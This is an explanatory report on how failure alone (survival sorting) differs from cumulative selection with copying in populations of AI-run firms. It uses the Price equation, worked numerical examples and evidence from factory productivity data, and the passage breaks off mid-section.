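# Sorting by Survival and Cumulative Selection in Populations of AI-Run Organizations

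## What sorting, selection and inheritance mean

Survival sorting is a change in the make-up of a population that occurs because members with some traits fail less often than members with others. In cumulative selection, survivors also pass on their traits, with alterations, and each round of failure and copying starts from what earlier rounds kept. Biologists developed these ideas for organisms, and economists have applied them to firms. They now matter for AI because AI agents have begun to run businesses, and several writers expect competition to shape those businesses in ways that nobody chose.

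### One industry, two histories

Suppose AI agents run thirty small firms that sell bookkeeping to shops, and each firm's agents follow their own written instructions. Some instructions require a firm to keep a year's costs in the bank, while others have it keep only a few weeks' costs and spend the rest on advertising. In a bad year, customers pay late and twelve firms close, most of them with small reserves. No new firms open. The surviving firms are more cautious on average than the original thirty, although no firm has become more cautious.

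In the second history, the same twelve firms close, but the owners of the surviving firms see gaps in the market. To fill each gap, they copy a surviving firm's instructions, change a few lines and open a new firm that runs on the altered version. The next bad year affects a population that includes these new firms, and the owners copy the ones that survive to create the next batch.

The thirty firms are AI-run organizations, meaning firms or similar bodies in which AI agents make most of the decisions. The definition leaves out legal ownership because humans can own an organization that AIs manage. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes a legal form of this kind, the "A-corp", which humans would own and AIs would run. Early commercial cases look similar. Skyfall AI's Steve-001 system runs three businesses the company bought, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall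 AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. According to Skyfall AI's own announcement, a human owner keeps control of the overall direction and business-critical decisions, so this is a borderline case.

A trait is any feature that differs between organizations and can affect how long they last, such as the size of their cash reserves. If all thirty firms rent the same AI model, the model is not a trait in this sense, however much it influences what they do, because closures among them could not make it more or less common.

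The population in the first history is a closed cohort, which loses members and gains none, and the change in it is survival sorting. The second history has a refilled population, in which new organizations replace the failed ones. It also has inheritance, because the new organizations resemble particular earlier ones from which they got their traits. Refilling a population does not by itself produce inheritance. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) sets three conditions for replication. The source must help to cause the copy, the copy must be like the source in the relevant respects, and the information that makes them alike must come from that source. A new organization whose agents learned about cash reserves from the same textbook as every other organization's agents fails the third condition, even if it ends up looking just like an existing one.

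Parent and offspring must also be more alike than a randomly chosen pair from different generations (Godfrey-Smith 2007, *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*). This requirement is easy to overlook with AI-run firms, which may all be very alike because they share a supplier. The test is whether differences between the old firms reappear as differences between the new ones.

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports a small-scale simulation of the second history. Each population has twenty AI agents that earn money by answering arithmetic problems and differ only in their instructions. When an agent goes bankrupt, a new one replaces it. A language model creates the new agent's instructions by rewriting those of one of the five most profitable survivors.

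Selection becomes cumulative when such rounds follow one another. In a passage from *The Blind Watchmaker* quoted in a review on Spiral Nature, Richard Dawkins contrasts this with pebbles on a beach. Waves sort the pebbles once, leaving large and small ones at different levels. Dawkins calls this single-step selection. In cumulative selection, the output of one sieving becomes the input of the next, through reproduction or in some other way. The phrase "some other way" is rather loose, since it also covers a closed cohort that goes through several bad years, with each year's survivors facing the next. From here on, cumulative selection means only repeated rounds in which survivors leave altered copies.

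### Lewontin's three conditions

The usual test for evolution by natural selection comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. Individuals in a population differ (variation), different types survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). None of these principles refers to genes, and Lewontin explicitly said that cultural inheritance would do as well as any other kind, so the test can also be applied to firms.

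The 1970 wording of the third principle requires success itself to be heritable. Godfrey-Smith shows with a simple case that this requirement is too strong. If tall people have more children and height passes from parent to child, the next generation will be taller, even if height no longer affects anyone's success. Lewontin's later versions require only that the varying trait be partly heritable, and most people now use that form.

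The first history lacks one of the three conditions, heredity. The firms vary and survive at different rates, but none has offspring, so there can be no correlation between parent and offspring. Lewontin saw "no possibility of natural selection" in a comparable case, the stage before life began when complex molecules formed through ordinary chemical reactions without serving as templates for one another.

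Godfrey-Smith is a little less strict about what biologists call culling. In the example, a population contains types A and B, the Bs die of disease at a higher rate, and nobody reproduces. Godfrey-Smith thinks it "largely right" that culling is part of natural selection but not enough by itself. However, textbooks often define evolution as a change in gene frequencies, and culling changes gene frequencies. One can answer that the definition means change across generations, so we have to wait for the survivors to breed. But where generations overlap, it is unclear whether to wait for all the survivors or only the first. Godfrey-Smith concludes that asking for the smallest fragment that deserves the name "natural selection" is an empty question. Firms open and close all the time, so their generations overlap too. Whether the first history deserves the name is therefore not worth much argument.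 It matters much more whether new firms get their traits from old ones, because what the process can go on to produce depends on that.

### Sorting as a description, selection as a cause

Vrba and Gould (1986), in *The hierarchical expansion of sorting and selection*, used "sorting" to describe any differential birth and death among the varying members of a population, regardless of cause. Selection is one causal process that can produce sorting. They distinguished the two because living things form a hierarchy of genes, organisms and species, and sorting at one level can be a by-product of a process at another. Lloyd and Gould (1993), in *Species selection on variability*, added chance to the list of causes.

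If a survey of the bookkeeping firms finds that thin reserves have become rarer, it has so far shown only sorting. Late payments may have ruined the firms with thin reserves. A fire in a data centre may have closed a dozen firms that happened to be short of cash. Or a supplier may have withdrawn an AI model rented mostly by the less cautious firms, in which case those firms failed because of the model they used, and thin reserves became rarer only because those firms tended to have them. All three explanations fit the survey, but they support different forecasts. Only under the first would another year of late payments, with no other misfortune, make thin reserves rarer still.

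George Price used "selection" much more broadly than Lewontin did. Hodgson and Knudsen quote the definition from a paper of Price's published posthumously in 1995. Selection on a set, in relation to some property, means producing a corresponding set in which the amounts of the different members are "non-randomly related" to their values of that property. The definition is broad because a member of the later set can correspond to an earlier member by being a replica of it, deriving from it, or consisting of the same material. A firm that survives therefore corresponds to itself, and a closed cohort that loses its weakest members has undergone selection by this definition. Price called this subset selection, since the later population is part of the earlier one.

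Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish subset selection from generative selection, a term they coined. Subset selection is one cycle of interaction with the environment and elimination, after which the population consists of the surviving members. Their standard example is bankruptcy. Generative selection is one cycle of replication, variation and interaction with the environment. Copying passes information from old firms to new ones and creates new variants, and the environment causes some members to leave more copies than others. Neither kind of selection implies improvement. A wolverine that kills the slowest reindeer makes the herd faster on average, but Hodgson and Knudsen point out that it would still be selection if the wolverine killed the fastest, or if a dictator closed the most efficient firms in a country.

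This report uses "survival sorting" to mean selection without inheritance. The term covers subset selection with a systematic cause, so it is narrower than Vrba and Gould's "sorting", which includes births as well as deaths and chance as well as systematic causes. Godfrey-Smith calls the same process culling, and *The evolution of Gaia(s)*, an article on whether a whole biosphere could evolve, calls it "stability-based sorting". A related article, *Overlapping attempts to falsify and Darwinize the Gaia hypothesis*, mentions that the process can work only within the variation present at the start, which is its chief limit.

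### The Price equation

Price also left a formula that covers both histories:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz)

Here z is an organization's value for some trait, and w is the number of successors it has in the later population, where a survivor counts as its own successor. A bar marks an average, so w̄ is the average number of successors and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average trait. Δz without the bar belongs to a single organization: it is the average trait of its successors minus its own. Cov(w, z) is the covariance between success and the trait, positive when organizations with more of the trait leave more successors. E(wΔz) is the average of w times Δz over the original members. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, calls the first term on the right selection and the second transmission. (Gardner divides every w by the average beforehand, which removes w̄ from the left-hand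 side.)

The derivation starts from the average trait of the later population. Multiplied by w̄, this average equals E(w(z + Δz)), because each original member contributes w successors with an average trait of z + Δz. Subtracting w̄z̄ from both sides gives w̄Δz̄ = E(wz) − w̄z̄ + E(wΔz). The first two terms on the right are, by definition, the covariance of w and z.

Three of the bookkeeping firms, A, B and C, have cash reserves of 3, 6 and 12 months, an average of 7. Firm A closes and the others carry on unchanged, so w is 0, 1 and 1, and w̄ is two thirds. E(wz) is (0 + 6 + 12)/3, or 6, and the covariance is 6 minus two thirds of 7, which is 1.33. The second term is zero because the survivors' reserves don't change. Dividing 1.33 by two thirds gives a rise of 2 months, which matches the survivors' average of 9. The table compares this with three other possible outcomes.

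| What happens | w̄ | Cov(w, z) | E(wΔz) | New average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closes | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 | 9 |
| A closes, and B saves up to 9 months | 0.67 | 1.33 | 1 | 10.5 |
| A closes, and an altered copy of C opens with 9 months | 1 | 3 | −1 | 9 |
| A closes, and an altered copy of C opens with 3 months | 1 | 3 | −3 | 7 |

In the first row, the transmission term is zero because a surviving firm still has the reserve it had before. The formula doesn't need offspring because persistence preserves the trait here, as heredity does in a breeding population. In the second row, firm B has learned something, and the formula counts this as transmission because B changed without being replaced. The third row ends at the same average as the first through a different history, so an observer can't tell from the average alone which of the two occurred.

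In the last row, the average stays the same because C's success raises it by exactly as much as a bad copy lowers it. Lewontin described the three conditions as "necessary as well as sufficient", a phrase quoted in the textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, but cases like this are a problem for the claim that they are sufficient. Godfrey-Smith gives an example from the philosopher Robert Brandon, in which wealth is heritable and richer parents have more children, but children tend to end up poorer than their parents, and the distribution of wealth doesn't change.

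Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity, so it predicts nothing and holds whatever happened, even an accident. If a fire had closed firm A, the covariance would still be 1.33. Gardner removes luck by replacing the actual number of successors with the expected number. If each of the three firms had the same two-in-three chance of escaping the fire, their expected numbers of successors are equal and the covariance is zero. The result is sorting in Vrba and Gould's sense, without selection.

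People who make arguments about AI-run organizations draw on both histories, often without saying which. Arbel and colleagues expect badly governed A-corps to run out of money and "die", so that the survivors will be those that happen to pursue coherent goals. As stated, this is the first history, sorting by survival. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks, whom Pilgrim and colleagues cite, argues that AI systems will eventually meet all of Lewontin's conditions, which is the second, cumulative selection. Which of the two processes does each argument about AI-run organizations need? And how much can survival sorting do alone? In particular, can it make a dangerous trait common when no firm ever copies another?

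## How failure alone changes a population

Survival sorting can make a rare trait common without any copying, but in a closed cohort it does so by eliminating most of the firms. If new firms keep arriving, the population stays full and the trait usually stays rare.

### A closed cohort

Suppose an industry starts with 1,000 AI-run organizations, and 10 of them have a trait that helps them last, such as a large cash reserve. Each of the 10 has a 95% chance of surviving any given year, while each of the other 990 has an 80% chance. No organization changes how it operates, and no new ones open.

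After a year, the expected count is 9.5 firms with the trait and 792 without it. The easiest thing to follow is the odds of the trait, meaning the number of firms that have it divided by the number that don't. The odds start at 10/990, or 1 to 99. Each year multiplies the top of the fraction by 0.95 and the bottom by 0.80, so it multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or 1.1875. After t years:

odds = (10/990) × (0.95/0.80)^t

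The trait reaches half the population when the odds reach 1, which happens when 1.1875^t = 99. Taking logarithms gives t = ln 99 / ln 1.1875, or 26.7 years. The table contains fractions of firms because it gives expected numbers.

| Year | Firms with the trait | Firms without it | Trait's share | Average failure rate in the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 990 | 1.0% | 19.9% |
| 5 | 7.7 | 324 | 2.3% | 19.7% |
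| 10 | 6.0 | 106 | 5.3% | 19.2% |
| 20 | 3.6 | 11.4 | 24% | 16.4% |
| 27 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 51% | 12.3% |
| 40 | 1.3 | 0.1 | 91% | 6.4% |

By year 27, about five firms remain, and the share with the trait is about fifty times what it was at the start. Two or three of the remaining firms have the trait, compared with ten at the beginning. The share rose only because firms without the trait disappeared faster, as sorting added no firms that had it.

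In any closed cohort, the number of firms with the trait can never rise, so their share can grow fifty-fold only if the population shrinks at least fifty-fold. This holds however much the trait improves survival. Even if the ten firms never failed, they would need about 21 years to make up half the population, and by then only about 20 firms would remain.

The result is different for a trait that is already fairly common. If 200 of the 1,000 firms have it at the start, the odds begin at 1 to 4, and the trait reaches half the population in eight years, with about 267 firms still open. Anyone who expects survival sorting to make a trait common therefore has to state its starting share.

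### A refilled population

In most industries, new firms replace old ones, so the population is not a closed cohort. Suppose a founder opens a new firm whenever one of the 1,000 fails, and 1% of founders give their firm the trait, regardless of what the surviving firms are like.

A firm with a 5% yearly risk of failure lasts 1/0.05, or 20 years, on average. A firm with a 20% risk lasts 5 years. If founders open F firms a year, 0.01F of them have the trait and last 20 years on average, so in the long run the population contains 0.01F × 20, or 0.2F, firms with the trait. It also contains 0.99F × 5, or 4.95F, firms without it. The trait's share therefore settles at 0.2F/5.15F, or 3.9%. In a population of 1,000 firms, about 39 have the trait, and about 194 firms close and 194 open every year.

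The same argument works for any number of types, once firms of each type close as fast as founders open them:

share of type i = qᵢLᵢ / (q₁L₁ + q₂L₂ + …)

Here qᵢ is type i's share among founders and Lᵢ is its average lifetime. Each type's weight is qᵢLᵢ, and dividing by the total weight makes the shares add up to one.

In the refilled population, sorting raises the trait's odds to at most four times its odds among new firms, because firms with the trait last four times as long. In the closed cohort, the odds grow every year without limit. The populations differ because 99% of the new firms that refill the first one lack the trait. After 27 years, when more than half the firms in the closed cohort have the trait, its share in the refilled population is only 3.2%. For the trait to end up in half of all firms there, the firms that have it would need to last 99 times as long as the rest, or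 495 years on average. If firms with the trait never failed, they would accumulate and eventually take over, but they would need about 340 years to reach half.

The number of firms with the trait rises from 10 to 39, but only because founders keep starting new ones. Founders' choices matter about as much as survival. The trait's share would settle at about 7.5% if 2% of founders chose it, and at almost the same level if, instead, its firms lasted 40 years rather than 20. If founders copied survivors, q would change from round to round. Knudsen (2019), in *The role of selection processes in organizational evolution*, found in simulations that whether survivors have such successors has important consequences for populations of organizations.

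Sorting is much easier to see among old firms. The firms founded in any one year form a closed cohort, so the oldest firms in a refilled population have gone through the most sorting. Of the 1,000 firms, about 12 will have survived for 27 years or more, and nearly 10 of them will have the trait. Someone who studied only long-established firms could easily conclude that the trait had taken over the industry, even though 96% of all firms lack it.

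### Sorting runs out of variation

Hodgson and Knudsen describe subset selection mathematically as a contraction mapping. Each cycle reduces a set of firms to a smaller set, and after enough cycles one firm or none remains. Sorting may stop changing the population's make-up well before that, because it works on differences between firms. Once the remaining firms are alike in the relevant trait, further failures only make the population smaller. A variant that has died out does not come back, so the population can keep changing only if some other process supplies new variation. Subset selection does not explain what that process might be.

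The Price equation puts numbers on this. Let the trait z be a firm's own yearly chance of survival. A firm's expected number of successors, w, is then the same number, and since no firm changes, the transmission term is zero. The covariance of z with itself is its variance, so the equation reduces to

Δz̄ = Var(z) / z̄

Each year, the average chance of survival rises by the variance in firms' survival chances divided by the average. In the 1,000-firm cohort, the average starts at 80.15% and rises by only 0.03 percentage points in the first year, because nearly all the firms are alike. Between years 27 and 28, when the two kinds of firm are about equally common, it rises by 0.64 points. By year 40 the yearly gain has fallen to 0.2 points, and it keeps shrinking as the average approaches 95%.

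Hodgson and Knudsen write that each cycle of subset selection eliminates variation. This is right if variation means the number of different firms. But statistical variance can grow at first, as it does here until the rare trait reaches half the population. The process ends at a 95% survival rate because that was the rate of the best firms present at the start.

### At most ten bits from a thousand firms

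The more firms there are to choose from, the better the best one is likely to be. Selection of this kind can be measured in bits. Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, defined genetic information as the negative logarithm of the probability that it would arise by chance. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, used a similar measure for any process that steers towards some outcomes over others. His measure is the number of times 1 must be halved to reach the probability that a random draw would turn out at least as well. Each halving is one bit, so an outcome that only one random draw in 1,024 would match or beat measures 10 bits.

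Picking one firm out of N supplies at most log₂ N bits. Suppose each founder has probability p of creating a firm with some valuable feature. The chance that at least one of N founders creates such a firm is at most N times p. Even a perfect choice among the N firms therefore makes the feature at most N times as likely as it was in a single founding, and a factor of N equals log₂ N bits. For 1,000 firms, that is just under 10 bits. Only about one in a thousand cohorts of this size will contain a one-in-a-million firm.

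Spreading the failures over many years doesn't raise the limit. If half the firms close, then half of the rest, and so on, about ten rounds reduce 1,000 firms to one, and each round supplies at most one bit. A single disaster that closed 999 firms at once would supply at most the same ten bits. The limit applies to how far sorting can go, whatever its speed. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that subset selection can transform a population of firms within days.

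People use the same procedure with language models when they generate many answers and keep the one that scores highest. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that keeping the best of n answers shifts the distribution of answers by at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. The shift is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the factor by which selection has made each answer more or less likely, averaged over the answers that selection produces. For n = 1,000 the bound is 5.9 in natural logarithms, or 8.5 bits, slightly tighter than the simple limit of 10 bits.

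The true shift can be much smaller than the bound. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a model that produces only two answers, one good and one bad, with equal probability. The best of n answers is good with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which is 99.9% for ten answers. The shift never exceeds one bit, however many answers the model produces. It would be limited in the same way in an industry whose founders know only two ways to run a firm, even if the industry had a million firms.

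Ten bits can specify only a small part of an organization's design. Suppose the instructions for a firm's agents settle 40 yes-or-no questions, each with one right answer, and founders answer at random. A typical firm gets 20 right. Suppose also that the market always closes the firm with the most mistakes. The last of 1,000 firms will then typically have about 30 right answers, since roughly one founder in 900 does at least that well. Finding a firm with all 40 right would take about a trillion founders. More bad years won't correct any of the last firm's mistakes. Altered copies of that firm could start from its 30 right answers, but a closed cohort contains no copies.

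By comparison, Kimura estimated that evolution accumulated about 100 million bits in the 500 million years since the start of the Cambrian period. Breeding populations face limits too. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) proved in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* that population size and variation in fitness together limit how much information selection can add in one generation. If all members are equally fit, it can add none. Each round is still limited when members reproduce and pass on their traits, but the gains from many rounds can add up.

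### The best survivor need not be the best firm

In all these calculations, "best" means best at surviving, which need not mean best in any other sense, as Hodgson and Knudsen's reindeer example showed. Economists have found several ways that sorting can favour the worse option, and *When More Selection Is Worse* (Denrell, Liu and Le Mens, 2017) reviews them.

In two models, failure removes the competitors that are weaker at the time, and the population ends up with the worse option. The cause in a simulation by Denrell and James March is timing. Some firms had a technology with a fixed payoff, while others had one that paid little at first and more with practice. The technology that improved was better in the long run, but many of the firms that had it failed before it paid off, so it became rarer. In Glenn Carroll and Richard Harrison's model, the cause is numbers. Organizations of an inferior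 kind arrive first and become so numerous that their combined competition drives out a superior kind that arrives later.

### Chance that looks like adaptation

Luck also strongly affects which firms survive, and the fewer firms there are, the harder it is to separate luck from the effect of a trait. In the first year of the 1,000-firm example, the ten firms with the trait have a 60% chance of all surviving, while any ten ordinary firms chosen in advance have an 11% chance. A single good year is therefore weak evidence that the trait helps. Luck can also eliminate a trait that remains useful. By year 27, each of the ten firms has a one-in-four chance of still being open, and there is about a one-in-eighteen chance that all ten have closed.

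Suppose 10 of an industry's 1,000 firms have a blue logo, which has no effect on survival, and every firm has an 80% chance of surviving each year. After 20 years, about 12 firms remain. There is an 11% chance that at least one of them has a blue logo, and if one does, blue logos have gone from 1% of the industry to about 8%, which looks like strong selection. With 30 useless features of this kind, each belonging to a different ten firms, the chance that at least one appears among the survivors is 97%. A researcher who searches for features that explain survival will therefore nearly always find a candidate, even if none of the features had any effect.

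One remedy is to compare many histories. Hledík and colleagues tie their measure of information to repeatability. If selection has shaped a feature, populations that start out alike and face the same conditions should tend to end up with it. A feature that doesn't affect survival, such as a blue logo, could become common in one industry and disappear from another by chance.

Larger populations help with this kind of luck, but not when a firm's luck lasts. Denrell and colleagues simulated 50 firms, each with an even chance of being skilled. A firm's performance was its skill (1 or 0) plus random luck. Each period, the worst-performing tenth closed, and new firms with the same chance of being skilled replaced them. When firms drew new luck each period, the share of skilled firms kept rising.

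In another version, each firm drew its luck once, on entry, and kept it for life, as a firm might keep a good location. When luck followed a bell curve, the skilled share still rose. When luck followed a long-tailed distribution, in which extreme luck is much more common, the skilled share rose for a while and then fell back almost to 50%. Firms that had survived 100 periods were then less likely to be skilled than firms that had survived 20.

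This happens because the worst tenth always closes, which keeps raising the standard firms must meet to stay in. At a standard of 3, a skilled firm needs luck above 2 to pass, and an unskilled firm needs luck above 3. On the bell curve, luck above 2 is about 17 times as likely as luck above 3, so 94% of the firms that pass are skilled. With the long-tailed distribution from the simulation, only 59% are skilled, and at a standard of 10 the share falls to 53%. Almost every firm that passes that standard has had enormous luck, so one extra point of skill makes little difference.

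Denrell and colleagues proved that when luck is lasting and long-tailed, the skilled share of a closed cohort eventually falls back to its starting level, even in an infinitely large population. This reversal depends on firms competing for a limited number of places. If a firm only has to clear a fixed bar, such as staying solvent, the skilled share never falls. The effect of failure on a population of AI-run organizations therefore depends on whether they fail because rivals outperform them or because they run out of money regardless of how rivals perform.

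### Falling failure rates without improvement

In the last column of the table for the closed cohort, the average failure rate falls from 19.9% to 12.3% by year 27 and to 6.4% by year 40. It falls because the frail firms closed first, which moved the average towards the 5% risk of the sturdy ones. No firm's risk ever changed, though someone who had only these figures might think that the firms were learning from experience.

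Demographers call this unobserved heterogeneity, or frailty. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, worked it out for a cohort that consists of two groups:

μ̄(x) = π(x)μ₁(x) + (1 − π(x))μ₂(x)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the two groups' failure rates at age x, π is the first group's share of the survivors, and μ̄ is the observed rate. Even if μ₁ and μ₂ are constant, μ̄ falls as π changes. One of their examples is released prisoners, who are less likely to reoffend the longer they have been out. This may be because each of them gradually settles down, but it could also be because some had already reformed when released and others are incorrigible, with nobody changing afterwards. In one of their calculations, 80% of the cohort has a yearly rate of 0.06 and the rest have a rate of 0.01. The observed rate starts at 0.05 and falls towards 0.01.

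Officials can choose bad policies if they take a falling failure rate as evidence that individual firms are improving. In the cohort where 200 of 1,000 firms have the trait, the average failure rate starts at 17% and falls to 12.5% after eight years. A government might conclude from this that young AI-run firms need time to learn, and keep all 1,000 open with subsidies for eight years. When the subsidies end, the firms would fail at a rate of 17%, because the mix is the same as on the first day. An official who compared them with eight-year-old firms elsewhere might conclude that the subsidies had made them worse. Vaupel and Yashin describe a similar effect in medicine, where keeping frail children alive can make care of the old look worse.

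Failure can also make comparisons between populations misleading. Suppose two industries start with the same mix of sturdy and frail firms, but conditions in one are harsher on the frail firms. The frail firms there disappear sooner, so its old firms can have a lower average failure rate than old firms in the milder industry. Vaupel and Yashin show that this mechanism can produce the "mortality crossovers" that demographers find in human populations, where a disadvantaged group has lower death rates than another group at advanced ages.

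Sorting can also hide a change. Vaupel and Yashin imagine an animal species whose fatter members die sooner. Every animal gains weight between the ages of three and four, yet the average weight stays the same because the heaviest have died. Likewise, every firm in an industry could become more reckless while average recklessness stayed the same, because the most reckless firms went bankrupt. The selection and transmission terms in the Price equation would then cancel.

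Failure rates can fall even if all firms start identical. Suppose every firm opens with one month's costs in reserve. Each year a coin toss adds or subtracts one month's costs, and a firm closes when its reserves reach zero. Half the firms close in the first year. None can close in the second, because every survivor enters it with two months' costs in reserve. The share of remaining firms that close is a quarter in the third year, a sixth in the fifth, an eighth in the seventh and a tenth in the ninth. By then about 246 of an original 1,000 remain, with reserves that average about four months' costs. These survivors are safer than a new firm because they have won more coin tosses, but they follow the same instructions as the firms that closed.

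When a firm's luck accumulates over time, it follows a random walk, a type of model organization theorists have used for decades. Denrell and colleagues, who cite 1991 work by Daniel Levinthal, also ran a version of their simulation with accumulating luck. The share of skilled firms again rose and later fell, provided that enough firms closed in each period.

Differences in frailty, accumulated luck and real learning can all make failure rates fall with age, so a curve of failure rates by age can't separate these explanations. AI-run organizations allow a more direct test. An owner can open a new firm with the instructions that a long-lived firm started with and an ordinary newcomer's bank balance. If those instructions made the old firm sturdy, the new one should be sturdy too. If the old firm survived through luck or through what it learned along the way, the new one should fail about as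 often as any other newcomer.

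## How strongly failure has filtered human firms

In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that survival sorting can make firms look as if they had maximized their profits even when none of them knew how to. Managers face so much uncertainty that they try many different things, and the firms whose choices happen to be profitable survive. If wages rise, firms that happen to use little labour will close less often, so the industry will use less labour on average even if no manager has reacted. An economist can predict this without assuming that any firm knows its own costs.

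Milton Friedman went further in 1953 and used the same process to defend the assumption that firms behave like perfect optimizers. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization*, the introduction to a journal's special issue, contrasts his argument with Alchian's. Alchian claimed only that survivors would be better than the firms that failed, which is the most that sorting among existing firms can achieve. How much better depends on how strongly the market sorts, and decades of factory records provide evidence on that.

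### Splitting up an industry's progress

Productivity is output per unit of input. An industry's productivity is the average over its plants, with each plant counting in proportion to its market share. Foster, Haltiwanger and Krizan (2001), in *Aggregate Productivity Growth*, split the change in this average into five terms:

ΔP = Σ_C s₀Δp + Σ_C (p₀ − P₀)Δs + Σ_C ΔpΔs + Σ_N s₁(p₁ − P₀) − Σ_X s₀(p₀ − P₀)

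Here p is a plant's productivity, s is its market share and P is the industry average. The subscripts 0 and 1 mark the start and end of the period. C stands for plants that continue, N for new ones and X for those that exit. In order, the terms are called within, between, cross, entry and exit.

Suppose firms A and B each have 40% of a market and firm C has 20%. Their productivities are 12, 10 and 6, so the average weighted by market share is 10. A then improves to 13 and grows to half the market, B doesn't change, and C closes. A new firm, D, with a productivity of 11, takes the remaining 10%. The weighted average rises by 1.6, to 11.6.

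| Term | What happened | Contribution | Part of the Price equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within | A improved | 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 | Transmission |
| Between | A, already above average, gained market share | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 | Selection |
| Cross | A improved and gained share together | 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 | Transmission |
| Entry | D opened above the old average | 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 | None |
| Exit | C, far below average, closed | 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 | Selection |

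This decomposition matches the Price equation if each firm is weighted by its initial share and w is its final share divided by its initial share. In the example, w is 1.25 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. The covariance of w with initial productivity is then Σ_C s₁(p₀ − P₀). The between and exit terms have the same sum, because the weighted initial deviations from the average add up to zero across all firms. In the example, both the covariance and this sum are 1.0. The within and cross terms add up to Σ_C s₁Δp, which is Price's transmission term and equals 0.5 here.

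The entry term is separate because the Price equation assigns every later member to an earlier one, and D has no recorded parent. If D's founders had copied A's methods, D would count as a second successor of A. The covariance would then be 1.2 and the transmission term 0.4, and no entry term would be needed.

Success here means growth in market share as well as survival. In the closed cohort of the previous section, the number of firms with a useful trait could never rise, but their share of the market can rise if they take over the customers of firms that close. Growth can therefore spread a trait across an industry's output without copying, provided that firms with the trait grow faster than those without it.

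### American factories from 1977 to 1987

Foster and colleagues applied the formula to the US Census of Manufactures, which records individual plants. Plants in the same industry differed widely in productivity, and productive plants tended to stay productive for years, so there was plenty for selection to sort. Plants that closed between 1977 and 1987 had made 22% of output in 1977, and plants that opened in that period made 21% of output in 1987.

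Multifactor productivity, which compares output with labour, capital and materials combined, rose by 10.2% in the average industry, and output per hour of work rose by 21.3%. Foster and colleagues attribute 26% of the first rise and 29% of the second to net entry, the combined effect of entry and exit. The average shares and productivity levels they report also allow a rough split between entry and exit.

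| Share of growth, 1977–87 | Multifactor productivity | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Within | 48% | 77% |
| Between | −8% | 8% |
| Cross | 34% | −14% |
| Entry (rough estimate) | 20% | 15% |
| Exit (rough estimate) | 7% | 15% |

In 1977, plants that would later close had 4% lower multifactor productivity than those that would continue, which put them about 3% below the average of all plants. They made 22% of output, so their exit raised the average by an estimated 0.7 percentage points over ten years.

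The between and exit terms add up to Price's selection term, which is about −1% of the growth in multifactor productivity and 23% of the growth in output per hour. The 23% may partly reflect sorting by how much equipment plants had. Foster and colleagues suspect that the typical closing plant was smaller than others and had less capital per worker, which would lower its output per hour even if it used its resources well.

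Errors in the records probably make the first figure too low. If the census overstates a plant's output in 1977, the plant looks larger and more productive than it was, and then appears to decline in both size and productivity by 1987. This lowers the between term and raises the cross term. Foster and colleagues therefore ran a second version that averages the two years, which is less sensitive to such errors. In that version, the between term for multifactor productivity rises to 10%, the within term is 65%, and net entry hardly changes, at 25%. Results varied even more across the earlier studies they reviewed, in which change within plants explained anywhere from 23% to all of the growth in multifactor productivity.

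The figure for net entry is steadier, but much of it has nothing to do with sorting. The formula compares new plants in 1987 with the 1977 average, so their measured contribution includes ten years of general progress. New plants were very slightly less productive than continuing plants in 1987. Foster and colleagues point out that even if plants had opened and closed at random, net entry would have explained some growth, roughly in line with those plants' share of output. That share was a little over a fifth, so only the excess over it reflects a link with productivity.

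Melitz and Polanec (2015), in *Dynamic Olley-Pakes Productivity Decomposition with Entry and Exit*, argue that the usual methods mismeasure the contributions of both entry and exit. They compare new and closing firms with surviving firms in the same year. In Slovenian manufacturing between 1995 and 2000, the choice of method changed the measured contribution of entry and exit by up to 10 percentage points of productivity growth, and their method attributed much more growth to shifts of market share among survivors than other methods did. Applied to the American averages, the same comparison attributes roughly none of the growth in multifactor productivity to entry and about 9% to exit.

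The strength of sorting also changes with economic conditions. Within the same industry, American plants that closed between 1977 and 1982, which ended in a severe slump, had been about 5% less productive than plants that continued. The gap was about 2% in the recovery of 1982–87 and 5% again in the weaker years to 1992. Net entry also explained more of the growth in multifactor productivity in the two weaker periods (25% in the first and 35% in the second) than in the recovery (14%). *Firm Entry and Exit and Aggregate Growth* (Asturias, Hur and colleagues, 2020) applied the same formula to Chile and Korea and found instead that entry and exit explain a larger fraction of productivity growth when the economy is growing fast. In the paper's model, both productivity growth and this fraction rise after reforms that make it cheaper to open a plant or adopt new technology.

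The exit term counts plant closures, so a company that closes its worst factory and carries on contributes to it, although no firm has failed. Like Price's covariance, it also counts accidents. Its size depends on the time between measurements. American plants that close within a year hold about 2% of employment, while those that close within ten years hold 28%. The exit term omits plants that open and close between two censuses. The new plants of 1987 had already survived their first years, so the entry term includes some of the sorting among newcomers.

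### Efficient firms and profitable firms

Most productivity figures are based on revenue, which depends on both how much a plant makes and what it can charge. Suppose one factory makes 110 boxes with the inputs another needs to make 100, but sells them for $9 each while the other charges $10. The first factory is more efficient, but it ranks lower because its revenue is $990 and the other's is $1,000.

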